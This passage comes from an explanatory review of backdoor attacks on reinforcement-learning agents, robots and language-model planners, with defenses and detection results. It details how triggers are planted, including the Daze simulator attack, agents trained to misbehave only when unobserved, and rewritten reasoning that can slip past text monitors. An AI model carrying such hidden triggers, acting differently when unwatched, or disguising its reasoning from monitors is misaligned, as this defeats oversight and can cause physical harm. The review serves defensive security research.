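| Phone network, minimally responsive trojan | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Neither method found triggers in normal agents. In the ant race, random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse, so training an opponent did not help there. Plan2Cleanse also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger, averaging 46 for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. It can still miss a rare trigger, which the safeguard then cannot recognize.

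With the trigger shown, the safeguard raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse's unlearning. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from looking ahead in the simulator, which would help any agent. For ants, unlearning did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for the safeguard.

Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot races and 50 in the phone network. In the phone network, a correction took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for the control loop's limit of between 10 milliseconds and a second. Chen and colleagues don't report the time for the robots, which need 40 times as many steps.

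For Atari games, Chen and colleagues adapted the search to find patch triggers by covering one cell of the screen at a time and checking whether the agent's action changed. With the trigger present, the agent with the safeguard scored 0.95 in Pong, where a perfect score is 1, and 20.5 points in Breakout. Bharti and colleagues' filter did slightly better, with 0.97 and 21.5, but needed clean data. Chen and colleagues also tried to include SHINE but could not reproduce its published results, even after exchanging emails with its first author.

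### The reinforcement-learning rounds of TrojAI

In all these studies, the defenders also trained the trojaned agents. In TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, an evaluation team built trojaned agents for other teams to detect (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and a public leaderboard. Three of TrojDRL's four authors were on one of the detection teams.

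The evaluators thought TrojDRL's patches were too similar to the image trojans they were already using. They mostly trained agents in small grid worlds instead, where they could design new kinds of trigger:

- **LavaWorld.** The agent has to cross a line of lava by its only bridge. The trigger multiplies every number in the observation by one constant and adds another, and the agent then walks into the lava.
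- **Randomized LavaWorld.** The lava squares lie in random places. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which could occur naturally but rarely does.
- **Colorful Memory.** The agent has to remember an object from the first room and find it again at the end of a corridor. The trigger is a pattern of wall colors that is out of sight by the time the agent chooses, so the agent has to remember the trigger too.
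- **Safety Gymnasium.** A wheeled robot drives to a target and avoids an obstacle. Other objects normally wander at random. If they flank or follow the robot, it heads for the obstacle.

The Safety Gymnasium trigger is similar to BackdooRL's, since bystanders activate it just by moving in a certain way. The evaluators planted all these trojans by changing the rewards in part of the training. They found that the best mix of clean and poisoned training depended on the environment, the trigger and the target behavior.

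They also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They rewarded agents for misbehaving when an observer was absent. No such turn arose by itself in training, but they could easily plant the same behavior as a trojan.

A detector received a model and returned the probability that it contained a trojan. Teams developed their detectors on a public set of labeled models, and NIST scored them on a hidden set. Later rounds released fewer public models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. In 2023, researchers from the program described a detector that learns from labeled agents to estimate the probability of a trojan from features of the agents' observations. It would have little to learn from in a round with only two labeled models.

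The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty is 2.3 for giving a clean model a 90% chance of containing a trojan, and 6.9 for giving it 99.9%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties, so the program switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random trojaned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that scores two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones 0.5 and 0.1 ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75.

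The program's conclusions cover all types of model, including image classifiers and language models. Two approaches to detection worked. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and does best on small models when clean and trojaned examples are available for comparison. Many game-playing and control policies are small, but a user who downloads one seldom has such examples. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, was arguably the most successful in the competitive rounds, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computation. Detectors that worked for one type of model often failed on another, and adapting them took significant work.

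Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in the same way as a planted trigger. This makes it harder to tell whether a suspicious model has been tampered with. PolicyCleanse found no such weaknesses in its clean agents, but it looked only for short sequences of moves that make an agent collapse.

They consider completely removing a trojan an unsolved problem, because a defender can weaken one but cannot be certain that nothing remains. They recommend that organizations check where a model came from, test it before deployment, and filter its inputs and monitor its behavior during use.

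## Daze: a malicious simulator and a trojan that reaches a real robot

Most robots that learn by reinforcement learning train in a simulator, because trial and error on real hardware is slow and mistakes are expensive. One policy that drives a small robot across an intersection took two million training steps. At ten steps a second, a real robot would have to drive for about 56 hours, crashing into things throughout. A simulator can run hundreds or thousands of copies of the robot at once, and crashes do no damage. Developers often use a simulator that somebody else wrote, or train on a cloud service that provides one.

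In a typical setup, the training program sends an action to the simulator, which calculates the physics and returns the next state. The training program then calculates the reward itself, because the reward depends on the task and one simulator serves many tasks. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robot simulators, work this way. Their developers don't know what task a user's robot is learning, and they cannot see or change its rewards. A simulator's developer could be TrojDRL's weak attacker only if the simulator also supplied the rewards. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also need access to the rewards.

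*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack that plants a trojan without this access. Three of the four researchers earlier developed SleeperNets and Q-Incept. In Daze, the attacker publishes a simulator with accurate physics that alters only what the agent observes and, occasionally, which action it carries out. The attacker does not know the user's task or learning algorithm.

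### Random actions as a punishment

On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the agent's observation. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger without carrying out the action, and the agent continues from the same state. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator ignores the agent's choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. During this time, it also marks the agent's observations, for example with noise, to distinguish them from normal ones. The paper calls this state "dazed".

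Suppose the robot is holding a cup, the red sticker appears and the target action is again "open the gripper". Shelving the cup is worth 1, dropping it is worth −1, and γ is 0.9. The robot has two choices:

- It opens the gripper. The simulator leaves the cup in its hand and removes the sticker, and the robot shelves the cup one step later. The return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- It tries to shelve the cup. The simulator picks an action at random, so the robot shelves the cup half the time and drops it the other half. The return is 0.

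The robot learns to open its gripper whenever it sees the sticker. The simulator cancels this action, so no cup ever breaks there, but a real robot carries it out and drops the cup.

Random actions earn low rewards in almost any task, so the user's own reward function provides the punishment. The punishment also grows with the reward the robot could lose, which solves the problem that made TrojDRL's fixed rewards fail. If the robot still has a tray worth 5 to put away after this cup, shelving the cup is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Opening the gripper then returns 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, while refusing to open it returns the average of 5.5 and −1, which is 2.25.

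A robot that outputs continuous numbers will almost never hit the target action exactly. Daze therefore accepts actions close to the target, and makes the random phase longer the further the action was from it. The learning algorithm can use this difference in length to move the policy toward the target.

### What the proof assumes

The best action in a state is always at least as good as the average of all actions, and it is strictly better unless every action is equally good. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy π "reasonable" if, in every state s,

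V_π(s) > average of Q_π(s, a) over all actions a

The robot from the first cup example, which grasps the cup with probability 0.8 and shelves it with probability 0.9, is reasonable. At the table, its value is 0.376, while choosing at random would give (0.72 − 1)/2 = −0.14. With the cup in hand, its value is 0.8, and choosing at random would give 0.

The central assumption is that for every policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy does better in every state. In other words, acting at random is never part of the best way to do the task. From this, Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that has learned to do as well as possible in the malicious simulator:

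- It always takes the target action when the trigger is present.
- Its behavior without the trigger is also optimal in an honest simulator.

The proof of the first theorem compares the malicious simulator with a version that never takes control away from the agent. An agent that always obeys the trigger avoids every punishment, so the best possible return is the same in both. If an agent that sometimes disobeys could match this return, some of its actions would be random. Copying its behavior in the version without punishments would then give an optimal policy that sometimes acts at random, which the assumption rules out. The second theorem follows because an agent that never disobeys never experiences the random actions, and the rest of the simulator is honest.

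Rathbun and colleagues call the assumption "fairly weak", but a task violates it if there is even one state in which every action is equally good. Many tasks have such states. Once the ball in Breakout has passed the paddle, nothing the player does matters until the next ball. Rathbun and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent must choose between two equally long paths. They argue that the theorems probably still hold, because the agent will sooner or later reach a state where random actions do harm. They don't prove this, and the argument depends on the random phase lasting long enough to reach such a state. In Breakout, a short random phase may end before the next ball and do no harm.

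In the proof, the agent loses nothing by obeying the trigger, but in the working attack it loses one step, which is why the robot above earned 0.9 instead of 1. In a task where a short random phase lowers the agent's reward by less than one lost step does, disobeying is the better choice and the trojan should not form. For robots that must keep their balance, the random phase is much worse than a lost step, because a few random joint movements can make them fall.

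As in the SleeperNets theorems, the guarantee holds only if the agent reaches an optimal policy and the trigger never occurs naturally. The mark on dazed observations must never occur naturally either.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Rathbun and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared Daze with three attacks that can read and change rewards. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the return without the trigger, both averaged over five training runs and 100 simulated episodes. The poisoning rate in the Atari games was 0.3%.

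| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Untrojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 99.3% / 18,052 | 100% / 17,749 | 100% / 17,194 | 88.2% / 17,113 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% / 480 | 99.2% / 438 | 100% / 477 | 95.7% / 373 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% / 592 | 100% / 457 | 100% / 525 | 98.6% / 428 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% / 466 | 100% / 456 | 100% / 490 | 98.5% / 495 | 477 |

Daze does about as well as earlier attacks while needing much less access. The paper states that Daze also keeps far more clean performance than they do, but the table supports this only weakly. In Breakout, SleeperNets and TrojDRL both kept more, and in Frogger, Daze and SleeperNets differ by 3 points, with a spread of about 90.

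Clipping rewards, which cut SleeperNets' success in Frogger to zero, cannot affect Daze because Daze never changes a reward.

The robot tasks use continuous actions, and the poisoning rate was 1%. An attack counted as a success if every component of the action came within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Untrojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% / 1,628 | 20.3% / 604 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 1,736 |
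| Hopper | 94.1% / 2,322 | 25.6% / 985 | 7.5% / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% / −5.1 | 65.5% / −15.8 | 0.0% / −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% / 227 | 65.5% / 224 | 99.8% / 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% / 393 | 5.4% / 375 | 74.5% / 404 | 441 |

Daze does far better here, but the comparison is less fair than in the Atari games. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them, and they suggest that reward poisoning may need new ideas to work with continuous actions. They did not include UNIDOOR, an earlier attack that also covers continuous actions. They also left out Q-Incept because adapting it would have been a research project of its own.

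The target action in the first three tasks was −1 for every joint, which makes the robot fall over or stop. As with the targets in *TrojanTO*, this extreme action may have raised the success rates. The trigger in these tasks was an extra number added to the observation. An attacker could not show such a trigger to a robot, but it lets the tests isolate the training method.

Daze's poisoning rate counts only the triggered steps. The random phases altered another 2.0% of training steps in Half-Cheetah and 0.3% in Hopper. This share tends to fall during training, because an agent that takes the target action when triggered avoids the random phase. In Hopper, the length of the random phase affected the success rate much more than the poisoning rate did. Cutting the length to an eighth lowered the success rate from 92% to 40%, while doubling the poisoning rate lowered it to 86%.

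The attack also worked with two other learning algorithms. With TD3, it succeeded in at least 99.5% of cases on all three standard robot tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3 learns from the estimated value of the next state, so it quickly learns that dazed states are bad, while PPO has to infer this from the noisy total return. With DQN, Daze succeeded in 96.5% of cases in Qbert but only 74.1% in Breakout at the same poisoning rate, and the Breakout result varied widely between runs. This may be partly because the paddle can recover from a few random moves.

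### The intersection and the waiter

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two trojaned policies from the simulator to real robots. In the intersection task, a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled research robot, waits for a second TurtleBot to clear an intersection and then crosses. The second robot stops for a random time before it goes straight or turns. The trojaned robot receives the last eight images from a depth camera, which records the distance to whatever is in front of it. The simulated room had the same size and flat walls as the real one.

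The trigger was a small plus-shaped object, and the target action was to drive forward at full speed. The simulator varied the object's position and size during training, and in the laboratory the researchers hung a foam plus from the ceiling. Without the foam, the robot waited, for several seconds if necessary, and crossed safely. With the foam in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot.

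In the waiter task, a larger Fetch robot carries a red ball on a plate to a table three meters away. When the same kind of trigger was in view, the robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

These tests show that a trojan planted in a simulator can survive the move to real hardware, but not how often it does. Rathbun and colleagues don't report the number of physical trials or a success rate on the robots. Their evidence is video, photographs and a record of the robot's speeds in two runs of each task. Their table labels the intersection and waiter tasks "Real World Environments", but its figures of 92.3% and 93.2% come from the simulator.

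The conditions also favored the attacker. The real room closely matched the simulated one, and the depth camera was the robot's only sensor, so hanging up the foam plus affected all of the policy's sensor input.

### A printed patch on the floor

Many robots combine several sensors, and a physical trigger may affect only one of them. *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on a TurtleBot3 that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy receives a color camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor where the camera sees it, but the patch doesn't change the laser readings, which depend on where the robot is. A policy that learned the trojan with one combination of image and readings may not react to the same patch when that combination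 changes.

The robot's ordinary control software is another obstacle for the attacker. It limits the robot's speed, smooths its movements and steers it away from collisions, so the trojan's command may never reach the motors. Huang and colleagues call this "attenuation", and they left the control software on throughout their robot tests.

The DGBA attack trains the policy on a family of patches instead of a single one. The patches come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The attacker also varies each patch's size, brightness and contrast, and sometimes covers part of it, to imitate distance, lighting and dirt. As in BadRL, the attacker poisons only the most important training steps, but ranks them by the absolute value of the advantage. The poisoning rate was 5%. The target behavior was to turn left, turn right, drive straight toward obstacles or stop.

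On the real robot, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time with a PPO policy and 76.3% of the time with TRPO, an older algorithm. The PPO robot completed 89.1% of its normal runs. DGBA beat all the earlier attacks in the comparison, one of which reached 57.0% with a fixed trigger. Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version of the attack | Attack success | Normal runs completed |
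|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| No variation in size and lighting | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| Randomly chosen training steps | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| 10% of steps poisoned | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 15% of steps poisoned | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Replacing the family of patches with a single one halved the success rate, so a trigger that works in a simulator may be quite unreliable on a real floor. This suggests that many published success rates would be lower on a real robot with several sensors. The results come from one slow robot, with a top speed of 0.22 meters a second, in one indoor setting with stationary obstacles.

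DGBA also needs more access than its paper describes. The stated attacker can only insert triggered samples into a small part of the training data, but the method also adds a training step that pushes the policy directly toward the target behavior, and it uses the policy's own network to improve the patches. This requires control over the training run. The realistic attacker is therefore a dishonest training service, or someone who downloads a policy, fine-tunes it and republishes it, whereas Daze's attacker only has to persuade people to use a simulator.

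### Which attack reached hardware first

Rathbun and colleagues claim that Daze is, to the best of their knowledge, the first reinforcement-learning trojan to cause harmful behavior in real robots. Huang and colleagues write that earlier attacks had been tested only in simulation. Their paper went online in January 2026, a month before the Daze paper, *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. But the Daze paper appeared at ICLR 2026, which took submissions in September 2025, so its robot tests may be older. Neither paper cites the other, and the two groups probably worked in parallel. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they give success rates on the physical robot.

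Both claims hold only for reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already activated trojans on real robot arms controlled by vision-language models, and tests on VLAs followed in 2025.

More papers now report the number of physical trials for policies that turn camera images directly into arm movements. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested such a policy on two industrial platforms, with everyday workshop objects as triggers. In one task, the arm sorts screws into containers by color, and the trigger makes it drop the black screw while lifting it. In the best cases, the arm did its normal task in all 10 trials and followed the attacker's movement in all 10. With so few trials, either true rate could be as low as about 72%.

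### Tampered components and edited weights

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes attacks on two parts besides the simulator that developers take from strangers: the training software and the finished weights. TrojanentRL comes in through a component of the training software, which plants the trojan again even if the owner retrains the agent from scratch. Retraining removes it only if the owner also replaces that component. InfrectroRL alters the finished weights, with no training data and only minutes of computing time, so an honest training run doesn't guarantee that a copy downloaded later is safe. Its success rate was above 99% in all six Atari games tested. TrojanentRL's was above 96% in three games but only 23% to 31% in the other three, close to TrojDRL's results in those three. A developer would have to check the training software, the training run and the delivered file separately.

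In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a ready-made training partner corrupted only 3% of the training data, yet the attack's success rate peaked above 90% and the victim's returns fell by 80%.

### Checking simulators and training code

Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, either open-source or developed in-house, though they note that inspection is "not infallible". They did not test whether reviewers would find Daze. The attack needs very little code, and its author can disguise it as domain randomization, the routine practice of randomly varying a simulation so that a policy can cope with the real world. Developers commonly randomize colors, sensor noise and even the robot's actions, so a stray object in view or a few random movements would not look suspicious. Attackers have also hidden malicious code in open-source software before. In 2024, a developer found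 a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use.

A user could instead test whether the simulator carries out the commands it receives, since Daze breaks the link between the action the agent sends and the one the simulator executes. The user could switch off all randomization, save a state, send a command, then restore the state and repeat the command. In a clean simulator, the two results should match. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 10,000 test steps would contain up to about 100 triggers, and most would lead to a series of ignored commands, because a tester would seldom send the target action by chance. The user could also compare the movements with those in a second simulator. Rathbun and colleagues tested neither check, and an attacker could respond with a simulator that behaves normally until training has run for a long time.

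If the user can't switch randomization off, the disturbances may still reveal the attack. Ordinary random noise does not depend on what the agent has just done, whereas Daze's random phases begin only when the agent sees a triggered observation and doesn't take the target action. Rathbun and colleagues say that a detector would have to look for this dependence without raising too many false alarms, and they leave its design to future research. They expect detection to be difficult when thousands of simulated robots train at once. Developers can make it easier by adding their own randomization outside the simulator, so that any unexplained disturbance is suspicious.

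Existing defenses are less likely to help against Daze. Bharti and colleagues' projection filter and the trojan-removal method BIRD need clean data, which a malicious simulator cannot provide. The owner of a real robot could collect clean camera images from it, but Rathbun and colleagues add that triggers designed to evade both defenses have already succeeded.

For downloaded components and weights, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* recommends verifying the integrity of files, recording where each model came from and watching for abnormal behavior during use. It offers these as directions for future defenses and does not test them. Its examples of past incidents support the first two recommendations. In one, users of a development version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, installed a malicious package because it had the same name as a genuine one. As with datasets, checking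 the package against a known hash would have stopped the substitution but would not expose a dishonest author.

The best physical evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance in the robot's control software weaken trojans. These protections work even if the trigger and the policy's origin are unknown, but they are only partial, and DGBA still succeeded in 83.5% of cases with all of them switched on. Collision avoidance can stop a robot from driving into a wall, but it isn't designed to block a wrong turn or a full stop, which were both among DGBA's targets.

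## Trojans in language models that plan for robots

Many robots split the work between two systems. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, reads the instruction and writes a plan or picks the next skill. A separate controller moves the robot. To put a cup on a shelf, the planner might write "find cup, grab cup, walk to shelf, place cup", and the controller works out the movements for each step. A VLA does both jobs in one network.

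Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analyzed the security of a ground robot with this design in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*. An orchestrator program looks up each step of the plan in a library of the robot's skills and sends the matching commands to the robot. The researchers found that nothing between the user's instruction and the motors independently checks whether a command makes sense.

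A trojan in the planner only has to make it choose the wrong skills, because the controller can already perform them. The trigger can be a word, a scene or a document that the planner looks up. But the planner's output is text, so a person or a program can read it before the robot moves.

### BALD: a word, a scene or a retrieved document

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, describe an attacker who fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework and publishes it. Users have a reason to download such a model, because general models do these tasks poorly. In a highway test, fine-tuning on clean data raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69% to 100%. Their framework, BALD, has three versions:

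- **Trigger word.** The attacker trains the model to respond to a rare phrase that a clean model would ignore. Someone then has to insert the phrase into the planner's input while the system is running.
- **Scenario.** The trigger is a situation, such as a gray trash bin in the road. An attacker can set this up without access to the system.
- **Retrieved knowledge.** Some planners look up similar past situations in a database and add them to their input. The attacker adds an entry that is factually correct but contains the trigger word. When the robot meets a similar situation, the system retrieves the entry and the word activates the trojan.

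The scenario version is the hardest to train, because the model has to distinguish the chosen situation from similar ones. In a first attempt with GPT-3.5, the trojan activated in 94% of triggered scenes but also in 96% of similar scenes. Training on similar scenes with normal decisions cut these false alarms to 10%, but attack success fell to 18%. Jiao and colleagues then trained the model to first cite an invented rule, the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front", in triggered scenes and to reason normally elsewhere. Attack success rose to 78%, with 12% false alarms.

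BALD was tested on two driving tasks. On the highway, the planner reads how many seconds remain before a collision in each of two lanes and should choose the lane with more time, but the trojan makes it choose the other. In the city, the planner reads a description of a street, and the trojan makes it drive into an obstacle. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the highway, then in the city.

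| Planner | Trigger word | Scenario | Retrieved knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 95.1% / 78.0% | 100% / 35.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 100% / 100% | 74.2% / 86.0% | 96.8% / 35.5% |
| PaLM2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 36.0% | 95.2% / 35.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the scenario version's success rate is above 65%, but with PaLM2 it was only 36% in the city. PaLM2 also had the highest false alarm rate, 42% on the highway.

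The 35.5% figures come from the lookup step, which is the same for all three models. The poisoned entry described a gray trash bin. The system retrieved it in only 11 of 31 test scenes, and the attack worked in all 11. The highway entry was much more specific, describing a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and the system retrieved it nearly every time.

The third task was housework in a simulator, where the trojan made the robot put a knife on the bed. The word and knowledge versions always succeeded. The scenario version, which was triggered by any task in the kitchen, succeeded 85% of the time. Six of the simulator's ten standard tasks take place in the kitchen, so an owner would soon notice the behavior, and a real attacker would need a rarer scene as the trigger.

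Jiao and colleagues also tried several defenses. A filter that deletes the ten most unusual words from the input cut the word version's success in the city from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered accuracy from 74% to 64% and made the planner about eight times slower. It barely affected the scenario version's success (78% to 76%), because a description of a trash bin contains no unusual words. Further training on a small clean dataset cut the word version's success on the highway to 58%. Training on triggered inputs with correct answers removed the trojan completely, but this requires knowing the trigger.

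Other attacks plant the hidden behavior without retraining the whole planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes the Contextual Backdoor Attack (CBA), which poisons the worked examples in the prompt of a model that writes robot code. The hidden behavior activates only when a trigger word and a visual trigger appear together, so testing either trigger alone does not reveal it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, lists Robo-Troj, which hides the trojan in a soft prompt, a short set of trained numbers added to the model's input.

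### BEAT: an object seen from many angles

BALD's planners read text descriptions, so a trash bin is always described to them in similar words. Objects vary more in camera images. A knife on a counter looks different from every angle and distance, and other objects may hide half of it. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used such objects as triggers for trojans in planners that take camera images as input.

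The agents work in simulated homes and choose one action at a time, such as "grasp" or "move to". In OmniGibson, the trigger is a knife, and the attacker wants the agent to put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, and the attacker wants the agent to drop it on the floor. Once triggered, the agent needs nine actions on average to complete the attacker's task. It sees only the current image, but its input also lists its earlier actions and their results, which probably helps it continue when the knife is out of view.

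Zhan and colleagues first trained the agents on a mixture of normal and attack demonstrations. One agent started the attack in 81% of the scenes without the trigger. The demonstrations show what to do when a knife is in view, but they don't single out the knife as the reason for the attack.

Their solution, contrastive trigger learning, uses pairs of images. The attacker replays the same actions in the same scene with the object removed, so the two images differ only in the object. The model then learns to prefer the normal action for one image and the attacker's action for the other. For each image, training reduces

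L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)) ] )

Here a⁺ is the preferred action for the image, a⁻ is the other action, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from the first stage. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Suppose the knife is absent and the frozen copy gives both actions a probability of 0.4. At the start, L = −log σ(0) = 0.69. If training raises the probability of the normal action to 0.7 and lowers that of the attack to 0.1, then with β = 1 the bracket is 0.56 + 1.39 = 1.95 and L falls to 0.13. An extra term keeps the model from losing the skills it learned in the first stage.

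The table compares the trojaned agents with agents trained only on normal demonstrations. The last two columns give the results without and then with the contrastive stage.

| Model and simulator | Normal tasks, clean agent | Normal tasks, full attack | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 17% | 18% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7% → 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, EB-ALFRED | 32% | 34% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% |
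| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 19% | 23% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50% → 0% |
| InternVL3, EB-ALFRED | 24% | 26% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% |

The contrastive stage clearly works, but these agents plan poorly and fail at least two thirds of their normal tasks. They complete the attacker's task much more often, probably because it is always the same one. The OmniGibson images also had labeled boxes around the relevant objects, including the knife, which makes the trigger easier to spot, while EB-ALFRED had no boxes. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't allow the contrastive stage for GPT-4o, and attack success without it was 32% and 56% in the two simulators.

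The trojan still activated 92.3% of the time when Zhan and colleagues put knives in new places (bathrooms, gardens and garages).

Further training on clean data was the most effective defense the researchers discuss, cutting attack success to 0% after a few steps. They consider it too expensive for many users, though an owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own data may do it anyway. Adding an instruction not to take harmful actions cut attack success only from 77.9% to 64.7%. Activation clustering, which had also performed poorly against TrojDRL, detected 45% of the attack actions and wrongly flagged 35% of the normal ones.

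### TrojanRobot: a tampered link on a real arm

In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested their TrojanRobot attack on a physical arm. In the system they target, a language model turns an instruction into steps and names the objects involved. A vision model finds those objects in the camera image, and the arm picks them up and places them. The attacker is a contractor who assembles the system and inserts an extra module between the language model and the vision model. The attack changes neither model, so both can come from trustworthy providers.

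The extra module receives the list of objects and the camera image. It passes the list on unchanged unless the trigger, such as a yellow CD, appears in the image. For "put the cup on the plate", it might then swap the cup and the plate in the list, name the cup twice so that nothing moves, or replace one of them with an object of the attacker's choice.

In the basic version, the module is a small vision-language model that the attacker fine-tuned to swap objects. The other three versions use a large vision-language model with hidden written instructions. Strictly speaking, these three contain no trojan, because the hidden behavior is in the instructions, not the trained weights.

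The physical tests used a UR3e arm, 18 everyday tasks and four different vision models. Without the extra module, the arm completed 59% of its tasks.

| Version | Attack success, simulators | Attack success, real arm | Normal tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned module | 58% | 17% | 53% |
| Large model, swap objects | 86% | 35% | 50% |
| Large model, nothing moves | 86% | 56% | 59% |
| Large model, attacker's object | 90% | 44% | 59% |

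Attack success on the real arm was much lower in every version. It also depended on the vision model, ranging from 0% to 83% for the version that substitutes the attacker's object. The 56% for "nothing moves" may overstate the attack's success, since the arm fails 41% of its tasks and will sometimes leave objects in place without the attack.

The fine-tuned module's response to the trigger depended heavily on the viewing angle. It gave the attacker's output for 42% of the triggered images when the camera was within 15 degrees of the reference position, 25% at 45 to 60 degrees and none beyond 60 degrees. The large models handled new scenes better but made other mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the trigger, a blue block.

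Wang and colleagues found that compressing, blurring or distorting the camera images barely weakened the attack. Pruning or fine-tuning the small module helped slightly, but an owner can't do this to a large model that runs on someone else's servers.

### Whether a monitor can catch the attack in the text

The reasoning of the trojaned planners in BALD and BEAT would be easy to flag. Before BALD's driving model accelerated toward the trash bin, it wrote that the scene satisfied the invented law. BALD's household model wrote a correct plan for the dishes, then added a comment that every visit to the kitchen requires putting the cutlery on the bed. BEAT's agents wrote that a knife satisfied the "KNIFE law", and Zhan and colleagues counted false triggers by looking for such statements. A monitor could look for these statements while the robot is running, but neither paper tested one.

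An attacker could leave out the invented rule, but BALD's scenario version worked far worse without it. The rest of the reasoning is harder to flag because Jiao and colleagues had a language model rewrite it without openly malicious language. The driving model's output described the acceleration as a way to pass the obstacle safely. A monitor that checks only for hostile wording would probably miss this, but one that compares the decision with the scene should flag a car speeding up toward an obstacle.

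*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) comes closest to testing a monitor that reads the planner's sentences. It planted trojans in language models that drive a small robot car, with the ordinary phrase "robot car" as the trigger. Poisoning the sentence that precedes the command (for example, "Turn left") did not reliably change how the car moved. When the command itself was poisoned, which consists of a speed, a turning rate and a duration, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average. A monitor that reads only the planner's sentences could therefore miss a trojan planted in the command.

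Xie and Wei-Kocsis then had a second language model compare each command with the user's request and block any mismatch. Attack success fell to 20%, but the response time rose from under one second to between eight and nine. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 110 meters in that time. The delay matters less for a household robot that can wait between steps.

This check ignores the scene, so it might approve BALD's acceleration if the user had asked the car to go straight ahead. It could also miss TrojanRobot if it examined only the planner's output, which is correct until the extra module changes it. Comparing the object names that leave the planner with those that reach the vision model would expose the change, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

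Newer attacks use triggers that do not appear in the scene or the instruction. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own sequence of past actions, and in *StepTrigger* (2026) it is the contact state of a legged robot, presumably which feet are touching the ground. A monitor would have to judge the resulting command instead. The *Silent Sabotage* attack needs no training and places the malicious rule in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an owner can inspect.

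## BadVLA: making a vision-language-action model fail when a trigger appears

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a VLA doesn't write a plan its owner can read, so the owner can judge it only by what the robot does. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Xueyang Zhou, Tie and colleagues presented *BadVLA*, which they describe as the first trojan attack on a VLA.

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to put cups on shelves. It has a few hundred demonstrations but can't afford the computers to train a 7-billion-parameter model, so it pays a service to fine-tune OpenVLA. The model it gets back shelves the cups in the company's tests. In BadVLA, the service is the attacker. The service starts from the public weights and controls the training, but it can't change the model's architecture or interfere after delivery, so someone still has to put the trigger in front of the camera.

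### Why wrong labels did not work

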